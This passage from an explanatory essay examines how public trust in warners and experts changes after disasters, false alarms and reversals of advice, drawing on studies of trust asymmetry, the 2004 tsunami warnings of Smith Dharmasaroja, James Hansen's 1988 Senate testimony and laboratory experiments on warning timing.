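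In later experiments, the asymmetry depended on the kind of news and the industry. White and Eiser (2005) reanalysed Slovic's data in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* and found the asymmetry weaker for statements about general policies than for statements about particular events. They then wrote new statements about nuclear power and about pharmaceuticals, an industry people consider less risky. For pharmaceuticals, good policies raised trust more than bad policies lowered it.

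How an event changes credibility also depends on what people already believe. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but most of the British public already opposed such food, and people with clear views interpreted events to fit them. Only people in the middle still showed an asymmetry that prior attitudes could not explain. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) had similarly found, in two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, that people who distrusted an industry at the start trusted it less than others did after either good or bad news.

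People who start with different beliefs should still differ after the event, so continued distrust is not irrational in itself. Someone who gave the engineer only a 5% chance of being right should reach 34% after an explosion, and will still doubt her more than most of the audience does. But the explosion should make everyone much more confident that she was right. Someone whose belief hardly changes must think that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, perhaps because the plant that exploded was old or foreign. That may be a good reason or an excuse, and the only way to tell is to examine the plant.

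*Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) reports a survey experiment with 393 student nurses. A lack of communication about risks at work reduced trust in the people managing those risks more than open communication raised it.

All these studies concern people who run or regulate a hazard. The same asymmetry could help someone who warns about one, because an accident is evidence in her favour and people tend to trust bad news more than good. An experiment in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) supports this. It described managers who had either acted on signs of danger or dismissed them, and who had turned out to be right or wrong. Participants trusted the cautious managers more, and caution affected trust more than correctness did, which surprised the researchers. Even false alarms raised trust if the managers had been open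 about them. On the Bayesian standard, accuracy should matter a great deal, but the participants may have been judging whether the managers cared about public safety, which is also part of credibility.

### Who loses trust after a disaster

After Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, public trust fell in the organisations that dealt with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but for many other hazards it stayed level or rose. *Examining Public Trust in Risk-Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster* (Nakayachi, 2015) compared answers from 1,192 people in 2008 with answers from 1,138 people in 2012. The Japanese government had concluded that trust in scientists had declined overall, but Nakayachi thought the survey it relied on could not support that conclusion.

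This is roughly how trust should change, given the likelihood ratio. A reactor accident is much more probable if nuclear regulators are careless, but about equally probable whether or not food inspectors are careless. The surveys were four years apart, though, so other events could have contributed to the changes. A general rise in trust could also have hidden a small loss spread across every field. Trust can fall by much less than perceived risk rises, as it did in Lianyungang after Fukushima. After some disasters, trust in the authorities rises, as it did for most American government institutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

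There is much less evidence that accidents raise trust in critics. Nakayachi asked about organisations that manage risks, not about people who campaign against them. The best-known examples are anecdotes. Lerch and colleagues point out that after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press paid great attention to economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior ability, under headlines such as "He told us so". But newspaper attention does not measure public trust. People who see that official experts were wrong also do not automatically trust the critics instead, because they may conclude that nobody understands the hazard.

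Critics and officials also start with different levels of public trust. In postal surveys in Britain about mobile phones and the redevelopment of old industrial land, Eiser and White found high trust in scientists and doctors and low trust in business and government. A respected scientist who dismissed a danger has much more trust to lose after an accident than a company that few people believed beforehand.

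### When experts change their advice

An event often leads experts to revise what they said earlier. The Bayesian standard requires this when the evidence changes, but a reversal also means that at least one of the two pieces of advice was wrong. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) tested how people react to such reversals, using the changes in official advice during the COVID-19 pandemic.

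In the first experiment, in October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about masks, infection without symptoms, distancing and the spread of the virus by children. The passages, assigned at random, emphasised either that the advice had stayed the same or that it had changed. For example, some people read that officials had recommended masks months earlier and still did, while others read that officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them.

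People who read about changes rated scientists' expertise 0.44 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read about consistency, and their trustworthiness 0.36 points lower. For public health authorities, the gaps were 0.47 for expertise and 0.31 for trustworthiness, though the trustworthiness gap could be due to chance. Canadians who read about changes rated their willingness to download a contact-tracing app at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for those who read about consistency. Americans showed no such gap. Intentions to get vaccinated did not clearly differ, but more than 80% of participants already expected to get the vaccine, which left little room for an increase.

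In the second experiment, with 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020, some participants read a 98-word message before the passages. It explained that scientific knowledge improves over time, so authorities who always follow the best available evidence will have to change their recommendations.

| Average rating of public health authorities, 1 to 7 | Read that advice was consistent | Read that advice had changed | Difference |
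|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, no message | 5.30 | 4.91 | −0.39 |
| Expertise, with message | 5.01 | 5.09 | +0.08 |
| Trustworthiness, no message | 5.17 | 4.80 | −0.37 |
| Trustworthiness, with message | 4.98 | 5.08 | +0.10 |

People who read about changes rated the experts about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, unless they also received the message, in which case there was no drop. Vaccination intentions followed the same pattern.

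However, the message closed the gap both by raising ratings of trustworthiness among people who read about changes and by lowering ratings of expertise among people who read that the advice had been consistent. Experts who tell the public to expect revisions may therefore lose some credibility if none come. Gretton and colleagues had no group that read neutral passages, so the gap without the message could exist partly because consistent advice raised ratings.

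By late 2020 most Americans had heard that the advice on masks had changed, so the passages mainly reminded participants of it. The reminder was enough to affect the experts' standing, at least for a few minutes. Gretton and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may contribute. Once the newer advice seems obviously right, people may forget what the experts could not have known earlier and blame the change on incompetence or deceit.

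The experiments did not test what happens to an expert who withdraws an alarm. The passages described changes towards higher risk or more precaution, and people may be either more or less forgiving of an expert who starts cautious and then relaxes. The message also came from researchers, and Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that the public might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from the officials whose advice was changing.

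### Smith Dharmasaroja and the 2004 tsunami

Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's Meteorological Department, is one of the clearest examples of a warner whose standing changed suddenly. Barta (2005) told his story in the Wall Street Journal article *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role*. Smith had trained as an electrical engineer and largely taught himself seismology. He concluded that pressure building along the region's fault lines made a large earthquake inevitable, and that the resort island of Phuket was in the likely path of the resulting tsunami. Most scientists thought earthquakes near Thailand were too small to cause a deadly tsunami, and that the Indonesian island of Sumatra would shield the country from larger ones.

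Smith wrote to local officials in 1993, without effect. In the summer of 1998, after a tsunami killed more than 1,000 people in Papua New Guinea, he said publicly that one was certain to hit Thailand. He gave no date, but villagers on the west coast thought he meant immediately and fled to the hills, causing traffic accidents. Phuket's governor, Jadet Insawang, later said that more than 10,000 tourists had cancelled their trips. The authorities there sent out pickup trucks with loudspeakers to reassure beachgoers and warned Smith to stay away. He retired in 1999. Voice of America's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System* reports that officials pushed him out, while Barta writes that he had only a year left to serve when he spoke.

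The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 5,000 people in Thailand. Within days, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra made Smith a vice minister and put him in charge of a new disaster warning office. The government also removed the head of the Meteorological Department and ordered him to work for Smith during an investigation into why the department had given no warning. According to Fox News, the department said it had known about an hour ahead that a tsunami was possible. It said it had hesitated to warn people without knowing the size of the waves, because a warning could hurt tourism and anger the government. Smith thought its forecasters were afraid of being blamed for a mistake.

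As Smith's credibility rose, the government also began to act on his warning by building the kind of warning system he had called for. The head of Phuket's tourism association in 1998, who had thought the warning was a joke, told Barta that he was very sorry. But people can accept that a warning was right and still object to how it was given, and Jadet still thought it had been wrong to speak out without direct evidence that a tsunami was imminent.

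His later record was mixed. In 2007, after a magnitude 8.4 earthquake off Sumatra, he had to defend his own centre's decision not to issue an early tsunami alert, according to LIRNEasia's *Tsunami alert wasn't needed, says NDWC* (2007). When floods approached Bangkok four years later, LIRNEasia's *Human, not natural, disasters* (2011) cited both his success with the tsunami and his claim that Thais had brought the floods on themselves. He later predicted snow in northern Thailand, but none fell, which damaged his credibility, according to Bangkok Post's *Maybe we should prepare for the worst*. Critics were calling him a scaremonger again, and nobody took his warning of a severe drought seriously until water began to run short.

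An event that supports a warning is much stronger evidence for that warning than for the same person's next one. Suppose the engineer's audience thought there was a 25% chance that she was an excellent judge, whose warnings are right 60% of the time, and a 75% chance that she was a poor one, whose warnings are right 20% of the time. It would then give her warning a 30% chance of being right. After the explosion, that chance rises to 81%, as before. But the chance that she is an excellent judge rises only to 43%, and the chance that she is right in her next warning, about something else, rises from 30% to 37%. By this reasoning, the tsunami was strong evidence that Thailand faced tsunamis but only weak evidence about snow.

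### The warners nobody remembers

Smith's story is famous because the tsunami came, so it is not evidence of how often such warnings are right or how often governments honour the people who gave them. If 1,000 engineers each warned of a different flaw, with the same chances as in the example, 300 of them would be right. Over ten years, about 29 of those 300 would see the accident they predicted, and so would about 7 of the 700 who were wrong. Journalists could then report on the roughly 36 engineers whose predicted accidents happened. The public would probably forget the other 964, although about 271 of them were right about the danger.

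The same selection can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which forecasters predicted 10,000 numbers that averaged zero. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all the numbers, the good forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But for the highest 5% of numbers, the good forecaster missed by 1.35 on average and the extremist by 1.16, so someone who checked the forecasts only after extreme outcomes would prefer the extremist.

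Specialists also make the mistake of judging forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises two recent studies of weather models for doing this, which leaves false alarms unpenalised. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody examines their false alarms. That incentive is weaker when a warning disrupts people's lives. Smith, for example, suffered for his warning in 1998, when no tsunami had yet come.

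Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extremes, because extremes are rare. People who overreact to a few striking signs predict them often, so they make up a large share of those who predict one correctly. Denrell and Fang supported the argument with two laboratory experiments and forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. Experts who warn of a slowly growing physical danger may differ from economists predicting next year's prices, so the result is a reason to check an expert's whole record, but not to assume that the record is bad.

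One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited his forecast to a visit to a California jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Warwick Business School reports that in the two periods before that success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

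## Warnings given close to a natural event

Smith Dharmasaroja won respect when the tsunami he had warned of struck. The American climate scientist James Hansen became famous for a warning he gave during a drought and a heat wave, though he said neither could be blamed on global warming.

In 1988 Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, where he and his colleagues built computer models of the climate. Scientists had long known about the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and some other gases trap heat near the Earth's surface. By the end of the 1970s most of them expected pollution to warm the planet, but the historian Spencer Weart writes that they thought the warming would probably not become evident until around 2000. Environmental groups knew about the problem but gave it little attention, according to the American Institute of Physics, because it did not seem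 like a "back yard" issue that would move people to act.

### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 23 June that the Earth was warmer than at any time in about 100 years of instrumental temperature records. He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence" and said the effect was already large enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

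Hansen's best-known figure, 99%, was his stated confidence that the warming trend was real, a narrower claim than most people remember. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C compared with the average for 1950 to 1980, roughly three times the typical year-to-year variation, and he calculated that chance would produce so much warming only about 1% of the time. He relied on other evidence to identify the cause. The warming was about as large as his models predicted, and the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as one would expect from greenhouse gases. The New York Times nevertheless applied the 99% to the cause as well, and so did an Associated Press report that the agency republished on the thirtieth anniversary (Associated Press, 2018).

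Even the narrower claim leaves out how plausible a real trend was beforehand. If chance produces a certain amount of warming 1% of the time, the probability of a real trend is not necessarily 99%. Suppose a scientist thought there was a 50% chance that greenhouse warming had begun, and a 50% chance of warming this large if it had. The likelihood ratio is then 50% ÷ 1% = 50, and the scientist's belief should rise to 98%. A sceptic who started at 10% should reach 85%. Many of Hansen's colleagues also disputed the 1% figure, because the climate might drift naturally by several tenths of a degree over a few decades.

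Hansen knew he was ahead of his profession. His *1988* (Hansen, 2021), a draft chapter of his recollections, describes a NASA meeting on the morning of the hearing. A senior official said there that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming, and Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to. In a television interview, Frontline's *James Hansen* (2007), he said that scientists at later meetings had criticised the 99% statement as too strong. He thought his colleagues were unwilling to say as much as he had, though they may have believed it.

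### The date and the hearing room

People compared that summer's drought in the Midwest with the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. The Mississippi fell to a record low, and temperatures in Washington and New York repeatedly passed 100°F (38°C). It was about 98°F in Washington when the session began in the early afternoon, and several accounts give 101°F as the day's high.

According to a popular story, Senator Timothy Wirth, who ran the hearing, arranged for it to be hot, but he withdrew his own account of doing so in 2015. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate politics, collects the conflicting accounts. Wirth told Frontline in 2007 that he had chosen the date for its heat, and that "we" had opened all the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work. Newsweek printed the window story the same year. In 2015, the Washington Post reported that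 a bill's timetable had determined the date and that the heat was a coincidence.

The story about the date is older than Wirth's interview. The climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked 23 June months earlier because it was the anniversary of the hottest day ever recorded in Washington, and the sociologists Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee repeated this in 1993. The anniversary claim cannot be right, because Washington reached its record of 106°F in August 1918 and July 1930. The day of the hearing was not even the hottest of 1988, since the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported 102°F in Washington that August.

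The evidence that Hansen wanted a summer hearing is stronger. He had testified on a rainy day in November 1987, and hardly anybody noticed. He told Frontline that he and others then suggested summer because people would be more likely to pay attention, and he had given Weart a similar account in 2000. Neither he nor Wirth could have known months ahead that there would be a drought.

Television footage shows people in the room with their jackets off and a Senate aide fanning herself with papers, but bright television lights, a crowd and a very hot afternoon could explain that without open windows. The only direct testimony that somebody opened them came from Wirth, who later said it was untrue. The *Notes* suggest that he retracted the story because it had become politically embarrassing, as sceptics were using it to accuse climate campaigners of manipulation. That is possible, but it is not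 independent evidence for the original story. Wirth did move Hansen to the front of the list of witnesses, as Hansen confirms. One historian of the hearing adds that Wirth worried that the cameras might leave early.

### Why the warning became news

Hansen's testimony made the front page of the New York Times the next morning, under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate", and Schneider counted a dozen or more national television programmes on which Hansen appeared. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, attributed this attention to the weather. Scientists had made similar claims for years with little public attention, until the heat and drought created what he called a "social scare". In his view, environmental warnings are most likely to succeed when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events", and audiences become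 less receptive as their concern about the event fades.

Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, gave more of the credit to Hansen, who had learned how to speak to people who were not scientists. Besel compared his three appearances before Senate committees:

| Hearing | Conditions | Hansen's presentation | Coverage in the Washington Post and New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Summer | Methods first, many caveats | One article in the Post |
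| November 1987 | Rainy autumn day | Methods first, fewer caveats | None |
| June 1988 | Heat wave and drought | Conclusions first, few caveats | Both papers, with a front-page story in the Times |

In 1986 Senator John Chafee had to ask Hansen to slow down and explain what the colours on his map meant. In 1988 Hansen gave his conclusions in his opening remarks and mentioned the need for better models in only one sentence near the end.

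Comparing the hearings cannot show whether the weather or the speech made the difference, because both changed at the same time. But it suggests that summer alone was not enough, since the 1986 hearing was also in June. Other evidence favours Besel's explanation. Five other witnesses, including the distinguished climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, testified beside Hansen in the same heat, and none of them became famous for it. Greenhouse warming could also make news without a drought. The New York Times had reported a 1981 paper by Hansen and his colleagues on its front page, and Time magazine had put global warming on its cover in October 1987.

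Ungar's argument better explains the content of the coverage. Hansen had said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and the Associated Press opened its story with this. But according to Hansen, most stories said he had blamed the drought on it. His local newspaper in New Jersey ran the headline "Pollution raised risk of drought". NBC showed his testimony on the evening of the hearing and linked the greenhouse effect to the drought the next day. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* still described him as "99 percent certain" that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves. Journalists had a huge story about the weather, and Hansen seemed to offer an explanation for it.

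He tried to correct the mistake on a Sunday news programme three days after the hearing, using two large coloured dice. One represented the climate of 1951 to 1980 and had two red sides for hot summers, two blue for cool ones and two white for average ones. The other represented the end of the century and had four red sides. Viewers could see that a red roll was now more likely, and that they couldn't tell from a single red roll which die had produced it.

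Besel cites polls in which the share of Americans who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 38% in 1981 to 79% in 1989. Nobody can say how much the hearing contributed, because the eight years between the polls also included the 1987 magazine cover, several other hearings and the summer of 1988. People who had heard of the greenhouse effect also did not necessarily believe in it.

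### Whether the hot summer was evidence

Hansen's own figures imply that the American weather was weak evidence for his warning. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked in the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so without warming the chance of one was 33%. In his model, the chance in Washington in the late 1980s was between 40% and 60%. One hot summer was therefore only 1.2 to 1.8 times as likely with warming as without it. Someone who gave Hansen a 50% chance of being right should have raised that to between 55% and 64% after one hot summer.

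The summer of 1988 was much hotter and drier than the bottom of that range, and a rarer event might have been better evidence. But the model was too crude to be used to estimate how much more likely warming had made such a severe drought. The United States also covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface, and some part of the world is nearly always in drought. Hansen's maps for the senators showed that in any one month of the 1980s, almost as much of the world was cooler than normal as was warmer.

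The four warmest years in about a century of global temperature measurements had all come since 1980. If the years had fallen in random order, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 56,000. Successive years tend to resemble each other, so the true chance was higher, and a slow natural warming could have produced the same pattern. Still, for anyone who doubted Hansen in May 1988, his graph of world temperatures was much stronger evidence than the weather that June.

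The heat gave senators and journalists a good reason to listen to Hansen's warning, though not to believe it. Average temperatures in 2029 are hard to picture, and the drought showed people what was at stake if he was right. Senator Kent Conrad said that his state, North Dakota, looked like a "moonscape". It was a mistake to conclude that the drought proved Hansen right, and psychologists have since measured a version of that mistake.

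### Warm days and belief in global warming

In three studies in the United States and Australia, Li, Johnson and Zaval (*Local Warming*, 2011) asked people for their views on global warming and whether that day was warmer or cooler than usual. People who thought the day was unusually warm believed in global warming more, worried about it more and gave more money to a charity working on it than people who thought the day was unusually cold.

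People who are already worried about global warming may be quicker to find a day hot, so their beliefs could be shaping their impressions of the weather rather than the other way round. To test for this, Li and colleagues used instrumental variable regression, a statistical method that isolates the part of people's impressions that comes from an outside cause, such as the actual temperature, and checks whether that part is related to their beliefs. They still found the relationship. People's impressions also matched the actual temperature about three-quarters of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some People's Climate Beliefs Shift With Weather*.

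The proposed mechanism is attribute substitution, which is closely related to the availability heuristic. When people face a hard question, such as whether the planet is warming, they answer an easier one, such as whether it is hot today. In 2014, Zaval and other colleagues reported five more studies in *How warm days increase belief in global warming*. A warm day led people to overestimate how many earlier days had been warm, and this raised their belief in global warming and their concern about it. The effect did not depend on whether the questions used the words "global warming" or "climate change".

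If that explanation is right, reminding people of other weather should weaken the effect. Druckman (2014) tested this by asking some participants to remember how the weather had felt over the past year. These participants still noticed whether the day was warm, but it no longer influenced their estimate of the past year's temperatures. So the mistake may be easy to correct, at least for the duration of a questionnaire.

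The effect is also small. PsyPost's *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming* describes research by Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin, who combined five national American surveys with local weather records. They found that each 3.1°F above normal in the past week's temperature made people about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. At that rate, a week 10°F above normal would increase the share who said so by about three percentage points. Political differences were much larger. In Li and colleagues' research, Democrats scored 1.5 points higher than Republicans on a belief scale from 1 to 4, a difference of half the scale's range.

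Cold weather has the opposite effect. After heavy snow in the winter of 2009 to 2010, some American politicians said that global warming was a hoax. Across the United States, record low temperatures are associated with lower belief in global warming. In *Some people's climate beliefs shift with weather* (Medical Xpress, 2011), Ye Li said he wasn't sure people were being manipulated by the weather, but that for some of them "it's certainly pushing them around". Scientists who use a hot day as evidence of global warming can therefore expect some people to stop believing them when the weather turns cold.

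### Fires, floods and heat waves

There is only weak evidence that a flood or a wildfire changes people's minds about climate change much more than a warm day does. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion and found mixed results overall, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events. They found the studies hard to compare because they measured both weather and opinion in so many ways.

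The effect seems to fade quickly. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern*, matched large American surveys with government records of storms, floods and other events. People who had recently had more extreme weather nearby were modestly more concerned about climate change, but extreme weather over longer periods made no difference. Flood insurance take-up stayed above its old level for much longer after a flood, but households can buy insurance whatever they think about climate change.

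Some of the best evidence on whether people act comes from votes. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared California neighbourhoods before and after wildfires. Among people living within 5 km of a recent fire, support for ballot measures that would impose costs to protect the climate rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. Beyond 15 km, the effect was close to zero. A change of 5 to 6 points could decide a close local vote, but very few Californians live within 5 km of any given fire.

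The increase was concentrated in areas that voted Democratic and was nearly zero in strongly Republican ones. Republicans may have been just as frightened by the fires, but someone who blames wildfires on careless forest management would not take them as evidence about the climate. Similarly, Swiss supporters of nuclear power could follow the news from Fukushima without changing their position. The fires seem to have made people who already accepted the warning more willing to pay for a response, but to have done little to persuade those who rejected it.

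### When people connect the event to the warning

If an event changes opinion only among people who see it as part of a larger danger, experts might increase its effect by explaining the connection. Several surveys fit this idea. In *Attribution Matters*, Ogunbode, Demski and colleagues (2019) studied people in Britain after the severe floods of the winter of 2013 to 2014. Those who had experienced the flooding saw climate change as a greater threat only if they blamed the floods on it. In *Extreme Weather Event Attribution Predicts Climate Policy Support Across the World*, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries. People who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies, but for most kinds of extreme weather, living in an exposed place made no difference.

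Neither survey shows that hearing a scientist make the connection would have the same effect. People who already believe in climate change are more likely both to blame it for a flood and to support policies against it. Ogunbode and colleagues found that people's earlier beliefs, their party and the views of those around them all helped to predict whether they blamed the floods on climate change. McCright, Dunlap and Xiao (2014) studied the unusually warm American winter of 2012 and found that the actual temperature influenced whether people noticed the warmth, but not whether they attributed it to global warming. That depended more on their politics, their existing beliefs and how much they thought scientists agreed. This last factor suggests that scientists could make some difference, though people's politics can also affect how much agreement they see.

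Scientists can now say much more about single events than Hansen could. After the heat wave on the Pacific coast of Canada and the United States in June 2021, World Weather Attribution, an international group of researchers, estimated that it would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. If the estimate is right, the likelihood ratio is at least 150, compared with less than 2 for Hansen's hot summer, and people who became more confident after that heat wave had a much better reason than those who did so in 1988. Sceptics may not accept the estimate, however, because it depends partly on the kind of climate model they distrust. Researchers also tend to study an event because it was extreme, so a high ratio from one heat wave is weaker evidence than a rising count of heat waves around the world.

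### Warnings issued shortly before an event

Hansen spoke in the middle of a drought about a danger that would grow over decades. Weather forecasters, by contrast, warn about a particular storm and can choose how far ahead to do it. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment that used real forecasts of potentially threatening weather. The interval between the warning and the forecast event varied. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either a standard warning, which described only the weather, such as the wind speed, or an impact-based warning, which also described what the weather was likely to do.

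People were more likely to take protective action when the interval was shorter. Describing the likely impacts made no difference to how many people acted. The researchers suggest that fear of an imminent threat drives people to act, and that people who are already afraid have little use for further details. They describe the findings as highly dependent on context, but question the common belief among forecasters that impact-based warnings necessarily work better.

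Fear may explain the difference, but people may also have a good reason to wait. Bringing in the garden furniture takes ten minutes, and forecasts usually become more accurate as a storm approaches. A sensible person who hears on Monday about a possible storm on Thursday may therefore wait for a better forecast. Waiting also reduces the chance of preparing for nothing, which matters in places with many false tornado alarms. The finding that impact descriptions had no effect may also be specific to the setting. People who have lived through many storms know roughly what a strong wind does, so they may have learned nothing new from the descriptions. Descriptions could be more useful for a hazard that people have never experienced.

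A late warning also works only if people can protect themselves quickly. A family can move its car an hour before a flood, but a town cannot build a flood wall in that time. A late warning would also not help much with the carbon dioxide that worried Hansen, because it stays in the air for centuries.

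## Quiet years, false alarms and near misses

A warning about a rare danger can go untested for years while people keep taking a medicine or living beside a river without harm. Their own experience then counts against the warning, as it may have done for the repeat users of cisapride. Those patients differed from new users in several ways, so Barron and colleagues designed a game in which players differed only in when they received the warning.

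### Fifty safe rounds

Each player saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and pressed one of them 100 times. One button always paid $0.10. The other paid $0.13 on average 999 times in 1,000 and cost the player $15 the other time. Before starting, some players, chosen at random, read a warning that identified the risky button and gave the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. The rest read it after 50 rounds, along with a statement that it had been true from the beginning. By round 51, everyone had the same warning, and nearly everyone had seen only gains.

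In the first study, with 62 players, those warned late chose the risky button 19% more often in the last 50 rounds than those warned early, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. The comparison was also flawed, because players who were cautious from the start had seen fewer of the risky button's good results. The second study, with 67 players, therefore showed them after every press what both buttons had paid. This time, those warned late chose the risky button in 80% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 53% for those warned early.

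In these two studies, the researchers excluded anyone who saw the $15 loss. This could have biased the results, because people who press the risky button more often are more likely to hit the loss. In a third study, with 46 players, they delayed any loss until the end of the game so that they could include everyone. The gap was about the same, at 71% and 46%. A delayed loss is also closer to how many medicines do harm.

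The 50 safe rounds gave players almost no evidence about the danger. Someone who pressed the risky button in all 50 would have had a 95% chance of seeing no loss, even though the warning was true.

### Why the early warning worked better

Barron and colleagues separated two causes by analysing 8,300 choices that 166 players made in the second half of the game. One is habit, which they call the initial history effect. By their estimates, an average player who had just pressed the risky button five times in a row had about an 87% chance of pressing it again, compared with about 20% after five safe choices in a row. Players who had heard no warning got used to the risky button in the first half of the game and tended to carry on with it.

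The other cause is primacy, meaning people gave the warning more weight when it was the first thing they learned. Primacy changed the chance of a risky choice by only about 7 percentage points in any one round, but each choice influenced the next, so the difference grew to about 20 points.

Habit explained about four-fifths of the gap immediately after the late warning, but its effect wore off, and by the end of the game primacy explained nearly all of the remaining gap. Across the last 50 rounds, primacy accounted for 70% to 90% of the gap. The split between habit and primacy is less certain than the gap itself. The analysis measured habit by a player's last five choices and attributed any other lasting difference between the groups to primacy, so it could have counted a habit formed over 30 or 40 rounds as primacy.

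A fourth study suggests that an early warning helps only if people have to use it. Its 60 players spent the first 50 rounds watching what the buttons paid before they started choosing. This time, the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even those who had read it at the start chose the risky button 77% of the time. A study this small could have missed a modest effect. But if the result is right, a school lesson about a danger that pupils will face in five years may do little, because they will have no decisions to make about it in the meantime. Barron and colleagues suggest that rehearsing a decision might be enough. They cite a study in which teenage girls watched filmed scenes about sexual health and had to say what they would do. The film reduced risky behaviour more than a book with the same information did.

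### Whether the late-warned players made a mistake

The risky button was worth about $0.115 a press on average, 15% more than the safe one, so the players who gave the warning less attention could expect to earn more. Someone who pressed it for the last 50 rounds would gain an extra $1.50 and run about a 5% risk of losing $15.

Barron and colleagues gave 50 other volunteers a full written description of both buttons to find out what people wanted when they understood the choice. Half had to pick one button for all 100 rounds, and 28% of them picked the risky one. The others could divide their rounds between the buttons, and they gave 24% of the rounds to the risky one. Most people apparently did not want this gamble, so the early warning moved players towards what they would have chosen with full information, but not all the way. This may be because seeing the $0.13 appear repeatedly is more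 tempting than reading about it.

The players were students, and a $15 loss in a game is neither frightening nor catastrophic. Product recalls provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Sometimes only 5% to 10% of owners respond to a recall. According to research that Barron and colleagues cite, owners are less likely to respond the longer they have had the product, even after accounting for how easily the company can reach them and how long such products last. Someone who has used a heater safely for eight winters may trust that experience more than the recall letter, or may think an old heater isn't worth the trouble of returning.

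### When the alarm is false

If an expert predicts a flood for a particular year and none comes, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Forecasters worry that too many false alarms will teach people to ignore them, just as the villagers in Aesop's fable learned to ignore the boy who cried wolf.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, a student read a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a night that turned out to be freezing cost $5,000. A computer aid recommended whether to salt. The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before it recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate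 Uncertainty*, gives the figures, from which one can also work out how many of the 18 freezing nights each version missed:

| Chance of freezing needed for the aid to recommend salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Money left after following all the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 |
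| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the warnings given by the best advice in the experiment were false alarms. Salting cost a fifth of the penalty for not salting before a freeze, so it was worth doing whenever the chance of freezing was at least a fifth, and on most such nights it did not freeze. The same reasoning applies to any disaster that costs much more than the precaution against it. The version of the advice with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and used up the whole budget.

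PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the students were less likely to follow the advice, trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions when the advice produced 38 false alarms rather than 29. The effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms to slightly fewer than the best advice produced did not significantly change how often students followed the advice or how good their decisions were.

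The students may not have been reacting to false alarms as such. The most alarmist version made 11 more recommendations than the best one, and following them cost $11,000 but saved only $10,000 in penalties. Students who trusted that version less may have noticed that the extra advice was not worth following.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Over about five years, 74% of tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms by the National Weather Service's definition, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*).

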